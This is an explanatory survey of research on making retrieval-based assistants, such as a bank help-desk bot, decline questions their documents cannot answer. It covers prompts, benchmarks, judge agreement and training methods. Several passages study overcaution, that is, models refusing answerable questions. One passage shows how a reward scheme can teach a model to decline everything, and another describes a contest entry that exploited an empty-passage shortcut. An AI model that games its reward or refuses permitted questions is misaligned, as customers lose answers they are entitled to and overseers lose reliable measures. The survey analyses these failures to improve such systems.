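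To test the cause more directly, the researchers wrote ten negative documents for each question and added them to the corpus. On average, the share of unanswerable questions that models declined rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, and the share of other questions they answered correctly fell from 71.4% to 70.9%. The retriever may have ranked the new documents too low to return them, or the many positive documents may have outweighed them. Changing the prompt raised the share declined more, to between 60.2% and 63.4%, but lowered the share answered correctly by about 1.5 to 2 points.

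A bank has more control over its corpus than the researchers had over Wikipedia. If many customers ask about next March's mortgage rate, the bank can add a line to its mortgage page stating that it does not publish future rates. The line would be in the same passage as today's rates, so the two would be retrieved together rather than ranked separately. This works only for gaps that the staff know about, and they would have to remove the line if the bank began to publish forecasts.

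## Instructing the model to decline, in whole or in part

Telling the generator in the prompt when to decline requires no extra search, model or training, and lets it decline only part of a question. A check on the passages usually gives one verdict for the whole question, so it can't by itself produce a reply that explains how to replace a lost card and adds that the pages give no delivery time for Peru.

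### The effect of a short instruction

Vahid Mohammadi, an independent researcher, tested such a line in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot from November 2026. He wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. One asks whether a migrant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered too. He paired each question with six alternative packages of reference material, of which three each covered one part, two each covered two parts, and one covered all three. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered.

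The incomplete packages were meant to lead a model to an unsupported answer. In the health example, one package states that the migrant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the migrant, but not what the payment buys. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them. A bank's pages could mislead a model in the same way if they stated that fees apply after six withdrawals and that joint account holders pay the same fees, but gave no amount.

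Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times with each of two prompts. The basic prompt introduced the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material. The other prompt added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to point out any part that the material did not cover instead of answering it from its own knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part separately. The percentages exclude the few parts that a model refused for safety or policy reasons.

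| Measure | Haiku, basic prompt | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, basic prompt | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

Without instructions on how to use the material, both models answered most parts of questions that the material did not cover, but they nearly stopped doing so when the prompt included such instructions. The high rates under the basic prompt therefore reflect default behaviour rather than an inability to decline. The instructions also led Llama to leave 7% of the covered parts unanswered. A score for the whole reply could easily hide these false refusals of part of a question.

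A bank should not expect 0% from its own assistant. Only 25 of the cases had an uncovered part, so a model that made no mistakes on them could still fail on about one in nine such cases. The material was also short and written for the test, whereas a retriever returns longer text with irrelevant passages mixed in. In the earlier test on Singapore government policy, GPT-4o answered 39% of the uncovered questions despite a similar instruction.

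### Answers that are stronger than the source

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors were answers that were more definite than the source. For one question, the source said that many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered with a flat "No". For another, the source said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the model said that the score needed is 6.5.

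One of the bank's pages might state that most transfers arrive within two hours, and the assistant might tell a customer that their transfer will arrive within two hours. If that transfer is one of the exceptions, the customer could miss a payment deadline. The error is hard to notice because the reply cites the right page and closely matches its wording.

Mohammadi found these cases hard to judge as well. He labelled three samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 parts in the first round, which had no separate verdict for covered answers with an unsupported addition. After he introduced that verdict, they agreed on 18. With clearer rules and a new sample, they agreed on 20, or 22 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

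Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the second round, observed agreement was 18/30, or 0.60. The published kappa of 0.45 implies chance agreement of about 0.27, since (0.60 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) is 0.45. Kappa was 0.89 in the first round and 0.52 in the third, or 0.61 with Sonnet. Mohammadi attributed five of the 12 disagreements in the second round to errors in his own hand labels and called four borderline.

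RAGAS faithfulness, a common automatic score, did worse than the judge. It measures the share of a reply's statements that the passages support. All 20 hand-labelled replies scored below full marks, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. The score counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported because no passage contains that statement, and it treats advice and simple arithmetic the same way. A bank that tuned its assistant to raise this score could discourage correct partial refusals.

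The choice of judge also changed which model looked better. The table shows two judges' scores for the same replies.

| Measure | Model | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly, basic prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, with instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 17% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% |

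With Haiku as judge, Haiku led Llama by 10 percentage points under the basic prompt (95% interval: 1 to 19). With Sonnet as judge, Haiku trailed by 2 points, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead, so the two models were indistinguishable. Haiku may have favoured its own replies, or it may have been a lenient judge in general, since it was lenient with Llama too. The data can't show which. The lower rows matter more to the bank. According to the stricter judge, about one in six covered answers still contained an unsupported addition after the instruction, so the 2% figure was probably much too low.

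### Missing evidence and false evidence

Telling a model to decline when the passages lack an answer helps less when they contain a wrong one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Yohanes Andre Setiawan, August 2026) separates these two situations with a test called GRAB-RAG. Three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) receive the same questions with the passages in four different states.

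| State | The five passages | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain the answer or part of the evidence for it, with repeats to fill the places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three like those above and two related passages without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five related passages without the answer | Decline |
| Misleading | One passage altered to give a wrong answer and four related passages without the answer | Decline |

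For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the original passage names Tami Lynn and gives her year and place of birth. The altered version replaces her name with Anne Archer's and leaves the rest unchanged, so it reads just as well. Of the 1,000 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, 532 allowed a clean swap of this kind.

Setiawan compared five policies:

1. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages and has no rule about declining.
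2. The prompt adds a rule to decline if the passages do not contain enough information.
3. The prompt also tells the model to reason step by step about whether the passages are sufficient before it decides.
4. The model follows the second policy, then answers again from memory without passages. If it is at least 50% confident in the answer from memory and the two answers differ, the system declines.
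5. The model answers twice in the same way, but a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the confident answer from memory. If one does, the system declines.

The table gives averages over the three models and both sets of questions. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with supportive passages under the second policy.

| Policy | Misleading passages: answered | Supportive passages: answered | Degraded passages: declined |
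|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about declining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Rule to decline | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Rule and reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Check for contradiction | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

Under this rule, no model answered more than 1% of the questions whose evidence was missing, according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction puts the limit at 3%. With one misleading passage, the same models answered 41.6% of questions on average, ranging from 13.6% for one model on HotpotQA to 74.3% for another on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were right.

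The result for missing evidence is far better than that of the 12 open models described earlier, which often answered despite an explicit instruction to decline. The reason is unclear, but GRAB-RAG required every reply to include a separate field containing either "answer" or "abstain", which may have made declining more likely. Its related passages may also have been further from answering the question. A bank could easily copy and test the required field.

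When the passages were good, the rule also led models to decline 378 questions that they had answered without it, and 46% of those answers had been correct. Asking models to reason first increased the false refusals and barely helped with misleading passages.

This is because the rule makes a model look for missing information, and the altered passage isn't missing any. Even a model that reasons carefully about whether the passages are sufficient will conclude that they are, since a false statement can answer a question as completely as a true one. The model would need evidence from elsewhere to tell that the passage is wrong.

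Under the strict definition for a closed-corpus assistant, an answer that repeats a false help page still counts as supported. An assistant that quotes an old savings rate from an out-of-date page has followed its instructions, and the error is in the page. The remedy is to maintain the corpus, for example by giving each page an owner and a review date, and by keeping each rate on a single page so that no old copies remain elsewhere.

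The two policies that compare the passages with the model's memory would suit a bank badly. Even in GRAB-RAG, they cut the share of misleading questions answered to about 14% only by also rejecting many good answers. The model's memory may also be out of date. If the bank has updated its savings page to 2% but the model still gives 2.5% from memory with high confidence, the system would decline a question that the page answers correctly. Comparing one page with another makes more sense, because if they disagree, the assistant has reason to decline and alert the staff. GRAB-RAG did not test this, since only one of the five passages gave any answer to the question.

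These results apply to small models and questions with short factual answers. Larger models may detect more of the false passages. The small models detected them more often on HotpotQA, probably because changing one name can contradict a chain of facts that the other details still imply.

### Declining during a conversation

Customers often ask several questions in a row, and later ones may make no sense without the earlier ones. After asking about card fees, a customer might type only "And abroad?" *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one turn from each of 666 such conversations, which were written mostly by people and averaged eight turns. Its six document collections included 4,497 web pages from several banks.

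About 46% of the questions that the documents could answer at least in part depended on earlier turns. Rewriting these questions to stand alone before the search raised the average share of relevant passages found in the top five from 39% to 52%. On the bank pages, the share was only 32%, and each missed page can lead to a false refusal. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the bank pages were hard to search because they were long, depended on one another, and often resembled pages from other banks. A single bank's site only partly avoids the last problem, since pages about its various accounts also look alike.

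The prompt told each model to reply "I do not have specific information" if the documents held no answer, and to say that it needed clarification if the question was vague. The GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V3 often declined unanswerable questions, whereas no model had handled them well in the team's earlier benchmark. When a question was vague, models generally picked a plausible meaning and answered on that basis instead of saying that they needed clarification.

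The improvement on unanswerable questions may be smaller than it looks. Rosenthal and colleagues report it for a setting where the generator receives only the passages that annotators marked as relevant. An unanswerable question has no such passages, so the models probably received none. A bank's retriever would instead return passages about withdrawals when a customer asks about the withdrawal fee, even if none of them states the fee.

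#### A contest with an easy way to recognise unanswerable questions

A contest on conversations of this kind, part of the SemEval-2026 series in language technology, showed how much the empty list gives away. IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the organisers' page, describes three tasks. Teams could retrieve passages (Task A), answer from the passages that annotators had marked (Task B), or do both steps themselves (Task C). The organisers withheld the labels that showed which questions were answerable. They ranked the answers by the harmonic mean of three scores, two for how well a reply matches a reference answer and one for how faithful it is to the passages:

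harmonic mean = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report scores of 0.384, 0.598 and 0.729 for their entry in Task C, with a harmonic mean of 0.531. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.570 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the weakest score. On an unanswerable question, a refusal earned full marks and an answer earned none.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won Task B with a score of 0.783, against 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. Seven language models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one most faithful to the passages. The team noticed that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so their program replied "I don't have an answer" whenever no passages were supplied, and it scored perfectly on those questions. According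 to their breakdown, this fixed reply contributed 0.23 of the 0.783. The average on the remaining questions works out to about 0.71.

The team reported this weakness and recommended adding irrelevant passages to such questions in future. They also found that language models often failed to decline when they had to handle the empty list themselves. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79% of the questions, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters declined 54%, and Qwen2.5 32B declined 24%. All three models' prompts included an example of declining when there were no passages. A bank that sets a minimum retrieval score can avoid this risk by having the program, rather than the generator, send a fixed refusal when no passage reaches that score.

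Task C had no such shortcut, because the systems retrieved their own passages. Its best score was 0.586, but some of the drop from Task B came from failed retrieval. Other entries are better evidence that deciding when to answer was a separate difficulty. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, came second of 38 teams in retrieval but only 23rd of 26 in Task B and 20th of 29 in Task C. They attribute the low rankings mainly to having no explicit step for unanswerable questions. Their system's replies usually stayed close to the passages but did not always acknowledge that the information was missing. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, won the retrieval task and likewise concluded that judging answerability limited their full system more than finding passages did.

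#### Vague questions and the choice of prompt

The contest's leaderboard excluded vague questions, so teams had little reason to handle them well. Bondarenko and colleagues scored these questions separately and found that six models did poorly, with five below 0.38 and Qwen3-235B at 0.57. The winning method, which chose the most faithful reply, did slightly worse on them than the best single model. If a passage gives a $500 limit for withdrawals, "The limit is $500" is faithful to it even when the customer meant transfers. Checking only faithfulness therefore gives no basis for ranking a clarifying question above a confident answer.

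Putting examples in the prompt helped more than refining the instructions. With four example exchanges, GLM-4.6 scored 0.381 on vague questions, compared with 0.344 for a longer, instructions-only prompt. Llama 3.3 70B improved by about two points. The gains are small and come from only 78 questions, but examples are easy to add. For the bank, one example should show a partial answer and another should show the assistant asking what the customer means.

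A seemingly harmless line can also weaken an instruction to decline. The team had Gemini revise its own prompt, and the new version encouraged the model to "provide the most helpful answer possible" and to share partial information instead of declining. On a test of 96 questions, the score fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the models declined fewer unanswerable questions. A bank's prompt often contains lines about being friendly and helpful, so the bank should rerun its refusal tests whenever those lines change, even if the rule about declining stays the same.

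### Wording a reply that declines

Suppose a customer writes: "I've lost my card. How do I get a new one, how long will it take to reach me in Peru, and what's the limit on it?" The retriever returns four passages. The first explains how to freeze the old card in the app and order another. The second says that most replacement cards reach US addresses within five working days. The third gives limits of $500 a day for cash withdrawals and $100 per contactless payment, and the fourth gives the card team's phone number.

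A poor reply would explain how to order the card, promise delivery within ten working days and give the limit as $500. The assistant would be guessing the delivery time from the figure for US addresses and choosing one of the two limits without telling the customer. Replying only "I don't know" would avoid both errors but withhold the procedure, which someone who has lost a card needs at once.

A better reply would be: "You can freeze the lost card in the app, then choose 'Order a replacement' [1]. I couldn't find a delivery time for Peru in the help pages. They list five working days for most cards, but only for US addresses [2]. The new card has a limit of $500 a day for cash withdrawals and $100 for each contactless payment [3]. Did you mean one of these or another limit? You can ask the card team about delivery abroad on the number here [4]."

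#### Naming the missing fact

The reply names delivery to Peru as the missing information, because a general apology at the end would leave the customer unsure which part it applied to. It uses "I couldn't find" rather than "the help pages don't say" because the assistant has read only a few passages.

The difference between replying "the documents don't say" and "I couldn't find it" matters when retrieval is unreliable. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested three open models on 150 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. The models declined 21 to 33% of the answerable questions when they relied on retrieved passages, compared with 7 to 12% when they read the long text instead. The paper attributes the extra refusals to searches that missed the relevant passage. If a model also declined all 50 unanswerable questions, about 39 to 50% of its refusals would be of answerable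 questions. For those questions, "the documents don't say" would be untrue, while "I couldn't find it" would still be accurate.

#### Giving the covered part with its source

A citation after each covered statement lets the customer check it and shows which parts of the reply are based on the help pages. The reply should also keep the source's qualifiers, such as "most", "usually" and "up to". The errors in Mohammadi's pilot often came from dropping these words, so an instruction to copy them exactly is worth trying, though the pilot did not test one.

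A model that is careful about qualifiers should still answer the question. Bondarenko and colleagues describe a user who asked whether a training programme would charge any fees. The reply mentioned the salary and some possible costs but never answered the question. The expected answer was that the programme charges no fees, although participants might have to pay some optional expenses. Similarly, if a customer asks whether a transfer will arrive today and, according to the page, most arrive within two hours, the assistant can reply "Probably, but not certainly" and then quote the page. A plain "Yes" would overstate the source, and quoting the page alone would leave the customer to work out the answer.

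#### Asking about a vague question

Rosenthal and colleagues use three patterns for questions with several possible meanings. With two or three meanings, the assistant describes or answers each one. With about four to eight, it only lists them. With many more, it asks what kind of thing the user has in mind. It ends every reply by asking the user for more information. The reply about the lost card follows the first pattern because the passages give only two limits. If a customer asks "What does the account cost?" at a bank with six accounts, the assistant should list them and ask which one the customer means.

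Asking a clarifying question can save the customer time overall, even though it adds a step. *MAC* (2026) tested a system that asks such questions, using MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. Allowing the system to ask raised the share of completed tasks from 54.5% to 62.3% and shortened the average conversation from 6.53 turns to 4.86. A booking requires many details, such as dates and the number of guests, so the benefit may be smaller for help pages. When one meaning of a question is much more likely than the others, the assistant can assume that meaning and name it in the answer, as in "The cash withdrawal limit is $500 a day."

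A prompt that instructs the model to ask for clarification should require an actual question. The judge that Rosenthal and colleagues used to detect clarification did not count a reply such as "I can't answer because I don't have your location", since it contains no request for the location.

#### Saying where else to look

Moradisani, Zarrinkalam and colleagues (2026), in *Cause-Conditioned Multi-Task Learning for Answerable Question Suggestion in MRC*, object that a bare "no answer" gives people no guidance on how to recover useful information. They train a model to suggest answerable questions instead. A simpler option for a bank is to prompt its assistant to offer a related fact from the passages or the right contact. Both must come from the help pages, since a made-up phone number is also an unsupported answer. An offer such as "I can tell you today's mortgage rates" is safe only if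 the assistant has a passage that gives them.

The best referral depends on why the assistant is declining. The card team can probably answer the question about delivery to Peru, but nobody at the bank can give next March's mortgage rate, so sending the customer to a phone line would waste time.

The bank can compare two wordings by showing each to half of its customers. It should count how many customers rephrase the question, follow the referral or give up, and it should also read a sample of the conversations. A drop in phone calls is not enough to show that a wording works, because customers also stop calling when they believe a wrong answer.

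## Training the model to decline

Training changes a model's weights, so it can decline without a long prompt or a second model to check the passages. The results depend heavily on which unanswerable questions the training examples include.

An easy way to make such examples is to pair questions with random passages. In 2024, Abdumalikov and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. They fine-tuned (trained further) T5, an older language model, on questions from Natural Questions, teaching it to give the answer when a question came with its proper passage and to write "unanswerable" when it came with a random one.

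The researchers then tested the model on new random passages and on two sets of passages written by ChatGPT. Passages in the first set discussed the question without answering it, and those in the second mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage in the first set praised the actor without naming him. The one in the second set named the actor, Jack Gleeson, but described him walking through Dublin. The table gives the share of questions that the larger of two T5 models declined.

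| Test passage | Trained with random passages | SQuAD 2.0 questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Discusses the question without answering it | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Mentions the answer in another context | 68.1% | 100.0% |

The model had apparently learned to check whether the passage matched the question's topic, which was enough to pass the training task. A bank's assistant trained this way could decline a question about lost cards when given a page on mortgages, but invent a withdrawal fee when given a passage on withdrawals that doesn't state one.

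Adding the closely matched unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data worked almost perfectly on this test. However, the paper does not report how often the retrained model declined answerable questions, and a model that declined everything would score 100% in every row. Because ChatGPT's passages read differently from Wikipedia, the retrained model may also have learned to decline when a passage did not resemble the training passages that came with answers.

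### When training makes a model decline less

Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to decline by replacing some answers in its training data with "I don't know". They used 2,000 questions from Musique or HotPotQA, each with retrieved passages, and compared three versions of the data.

| Training data | Musique: declined | Musique: wrong | HotPotQA: declined | HotPotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
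| No further training | 11.8% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Every question with its answer | 0% | 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for 20%, all with insufficient context | 2.2% | 74.8% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

All three trained models declined less often than the original and gave more wrong answers. Replacing answers at random could not teach the model when to decline, because the replacements were unrelated to the passages.

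Changing the answers only to questions with insufficient context should have worked better, but most such questions probably kept their original answers. About 56% of the HotPotQA questions the researchers drew on had insufficient context, which suggests about 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples did too. The researchers changed the answers to 400 of those, so about 720 examples still taught the model to answer when the passages were not enough. They also kept the version of each model that gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely decline, and they report that training was unstable.

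The second row of the table matters even to a bank that does not plan to train its model to decline. If the bank fine-tunes a model on past replies to customers to improve its tone, and every example contains an answer, the model may stop declining altogether.

### Training on pairs of replies

Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. *Divide-Then-Align* sorts questions into four quadrants, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it, and builds the pairs differently for each quadrant. The paper counts an answer as known if the model gets it right in all ten attempts without passages. The table gives one invented pair for each quadrant.

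| Question | Retrieved text | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does APR stand for? (known, in the passages) | A definition of APR | "Annual percentage rate" | "I don't know" |
| What is the capital of Peru? (known, not in the passages) | The address of a partner bank in Cusco | "Lima" | "Cusco" |
| How do I replace a lost card? (not known, in the passages) | The steps in the bank's app | "Choose 'Order a replacement' in the app" | "Visit a branch with your passport" |
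| What will the mortgage rate be next March? (not known, not in the passages) | Today's rate, 4.5% | "I don't know" | "4.5%" |

The rejected replies include the model's own mistakes, both from memory and from the passages. They also include needless refusals and, in the last quadrant, lucky guesses.

The training objective adds three losses, which training tries to make small:

total loss = preference loss + β × imitation loss + γ × quadrant loss

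The preference loss is

−log σ( τ × [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)] )

P is the probability that the model gives to a reply, τ sets how strongly differences in log probability count, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose τ is 1 and the log probabilities are −4 for "I don't know" and −3 for "4.5%". Subtracting the second from the first gives −1, and the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the log probability of "4.5%" to −7, the difference becomes 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. The standard version of the method, which Shin and colleagues give, measures each log probability relative to the model before training.

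In this example the loss fell although "I don't know" became no more likely. The imitation loss, −log P(preferred), corrects this because it stays at 4 until the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability. Without the imitation loss, the trained model declined only 3.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 65.0% for the full method. Removing the quadrant loss, which trains the model to predict a question's quadrant, made little difference.

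#### Results and lost answers

*Divide-Then-Align* started from three models that other researchers had trained to work with imperfect retrieval. Two of them never declined, even when prompted to. The test questions came from three general-knowledge sets, and each question came with three Wikipedia passages. A question counted as answerable if the model knew the answer or the passages contained it.

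| Starting model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Given answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.2% → 63.7% | 0% → 65.0% | 46.2% → 65.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.0% → 67.9% | 0% → 56.7% | 51.6% → 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 64.5% | 10.2% → 67.9% | 45.0% → 67.2% |

Two of the three models gave fewer correct answers after training, and the third gave more. For each trained model, between 36% and 38% of the questions it declined were answerable. Declining some of these would be right for a bank's assistant, which should decline when the answer is found only in the model's memory.

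The share of training examples that preferred "I don't know" had a large effect. For the 7B model, the results were as follows.

| Examples preferring "I don't know" | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 43.0% |
| 70% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 43.4% | 65.7% |

Going from 70% to 90% lowered the rate of correct answers by 20 points and barely increased correct refusals. More data did not always help either. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs reduced the share of all questions handled correctly from 64.1% to 56.2%, which the paper attributes to noise in the added data. The paper gives the size of its training set as 10,000 pairs, but its main scores match those of its 5,000-pair run.

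A strict closed-corpus assistant needs the pair about Peru reversed, with "I don't know" preferred and "Lima" rejected. The paper tested something close to this by training the 7B model to answer only when the passages contained the answer. The model declined more of the unanswerable questions (77.3%), but when it knew an answer that the passages lacked, it still gave that answer 43.4% of the time. When only the passages had the answer, it was right 41.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% after the usual training and 61.7% before any training. The strict training used settings chosen for the usual training, so better tuning might reduce these losses.

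#### Weighting examples by conflict

ERA, the method of Shin and colleagues, uses the same quadrants and pairs but gives some examples more weight. Two small components added to the model each estimate whether the passages support an answer, one from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each divides a total of 1 among "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

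κ = s₁ × u₂ + u₁ × s₂

where s and u are the shares for "supported" and "unsupported", and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the estimates without and with passages. In the settings used, the weight of the preference loss is

weight = 1 + κ × (1 − uncertainty with passages)

Suppose the question alone gives 0.7 supported, 0.1 unsupported and 0.2 uncertain, as an ordinary-sounding question about a fee might. Adding the passages changes these values to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. κ is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57 and the weight is about 1.51, so this example counts about 1.5 times as much as one without conflict. If the second estimate is very uncertain, the weight stays close to 1.

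Shin and colleagues trained two newer models with both methods.

| Model and method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answered correctly when only the passages had the answer | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, *Divide-Then-Align* | 43.6% | 31.9% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *Divide-Then-Align* | 49.0% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 48.1% |
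| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 36.7% | 75.9% | 50.6% |

ERA kept more correct answers on both models, but on Qwen it declined fewer unanswerable questions. The middle column matters most for a bank, because the assistant's main job is to read unfamiliar facts from help pages. Even with ERA, the models did this correctly less than half the time. The scoring misses some correct answers because it looks for the expected wording, but the figures are still low. The comparison doesn't include the two models' results before training, so it can't show how many correct answers they lost after training with ERA.

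### Rewarding a justified refusal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies and is rewarded for the good ones. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used this method to train a model to decline and explain what is missing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples of answering and declining. They then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were impossible to solve, for example because a necessary condition was missing.

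For each problem, the model writes five replies. A program scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Every reply in the required format gets 1 point, and the rest of its score depends on its content.

| Reply | Question with an answer | Question without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
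| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A second language model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. A reply to the question about the withdrawal fee would score 1 for explaining that the page gives no amount, 0.3 for declining because the customer gave no account number, and 0 for answering "$5".

#### How a reward can teach a model to decline everything

Suppose the bank trains its assistant on 70 questions that the pages answer and 30 that they don't. Consider three ways the assistant might behave:

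- **Always answer.** It gets 49 of the 70 right and 21 wrong, and gives 30 unsupported answers.
- **Always decline.** It makes 70 false refusals and 30 correct ones.
- **Choose, with mistakes.** It answers 60 of the 70, 45 of them correctly, and declines the other ten. It declines 20 of the 30 and answers ten.

The table adds up the points under three rewards, assuming that every correct refusal has the right explanation and ignoring the point for format.

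| Reward | Always answer | Always decline | Choose, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 49 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 for a right answer or correct refusal, −4 for a wrong or unsupported answer, 0 for a false refusal | −155 | 30 | −35 |
| The *Abstain-R1* reward | 49 | −40 | 55 |

The second reward favours an assistant that never answers, though it may look sensible to a cautious bank. A perfect assistant would still earn the most, with a score of 100, but a model that makes mistakes can gain points simply by declining more. Once all five of its replies to each question decline and earn the same reward, none is above average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

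Liang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they removed the penalty for false refusals. The table compares the resulting model with others on a test built from the same data sets as the worked examples, plus unseen mathematics problems.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
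| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

Training with the penalty greatly improved the small model's handling of unanswerable questions and raised false refusals by only 1.6 points. Putting five examples in the prompt instead produced most of the increase in refusals without training. A larger model given the same examples declined almost as many unanswerable questions as the trained small model, explained more of its refusals correctly and answered far more of the other questions. Training is therefore most attractive when the bank has to use a small model.

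The model also needed unanswerable problems in its training to learn to decline reliably. Without them, accuracy on answerable questions rose to 67.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

### Data for declining in a large training run

Developers of large models now include declining in their general training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how one such project made its data:

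1. A program collects passages from openly licensed public sources.
2. A language model writes six short questions and answers from each passage, with a quotation as evidence. Filters reject unclear questions, and a further check confirms that the passage supports the answer.
3. Another review finds questions whose answers depend on a particular source, product or date. It replaces those answers with a code for "I don't know".
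4. A model answers each question four times, and the pipeline keeps only the fully correct answers and the refusals.

One question can therefore produce both an answer and a refusal as training examples. This method suits a general assistant that answers from memory, but the third step would mislabel many bank questions. The fee on a particular account depends on the source and the date, so the review would mark a question about it "I don't know", even though a help page might state the fee. A bank using this method would need to attach the page to such questions and keep the answer as the target.

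The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning on about 7,500 factual questions, half of them marked for declining. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, while a refusal earned 0.25 if the question had an answer and 1 if it did not. A model that could not tell the two groups apart would average 0.625 by always declining and at most 0.5 by always answering.

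The model avoided that outcome. On a test of factual recall, its accuracy rose from 23.5 to 23.8 and its score for avoiding false answers from 15.1 to 20.8. The latter score reached 34.9 after the developers merged this model with four others trained for different skills, so most of the improvement came from the merging rather than from the data for declining.

### Whether declining carries over to a new corpus

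Models trained to decline usually still decline unanswerable questions of a new kind, but they often decline answerable ones too. *Divide-Then-Align* tested its 7B model on HotpotQA after training it on simpler questions. The model declined 76.7% of unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 30.4% of answerable ones, down from 44.3% before the training. A version trained on HotpotQA itself declined 71.5% and correctly answered 52.0%. The model trained on simpler questions mainly fell short in recognising when an answer was available.

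Shin and colleagues found the same problem with questions about events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025. Each question came with one passage that contained the answer, four closely related passages that lacked it, and five unrelated passages. The model trained with *Divide-Then-Align* declined many questions it should have answered. ERA roughly doubled the score for answering and kept a high score for declining.

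*Abstain-R1*'s gains varied by subject. The model declined 60.6% of unanswerable questions about well-known and obscure people and things, up from 35.8%. On South Indian classical music the rate rose from 39.7% to 45.5%, and on school and university exam questions it did not improve. These questions came without passages, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would decline when answering from a new set of help pages.

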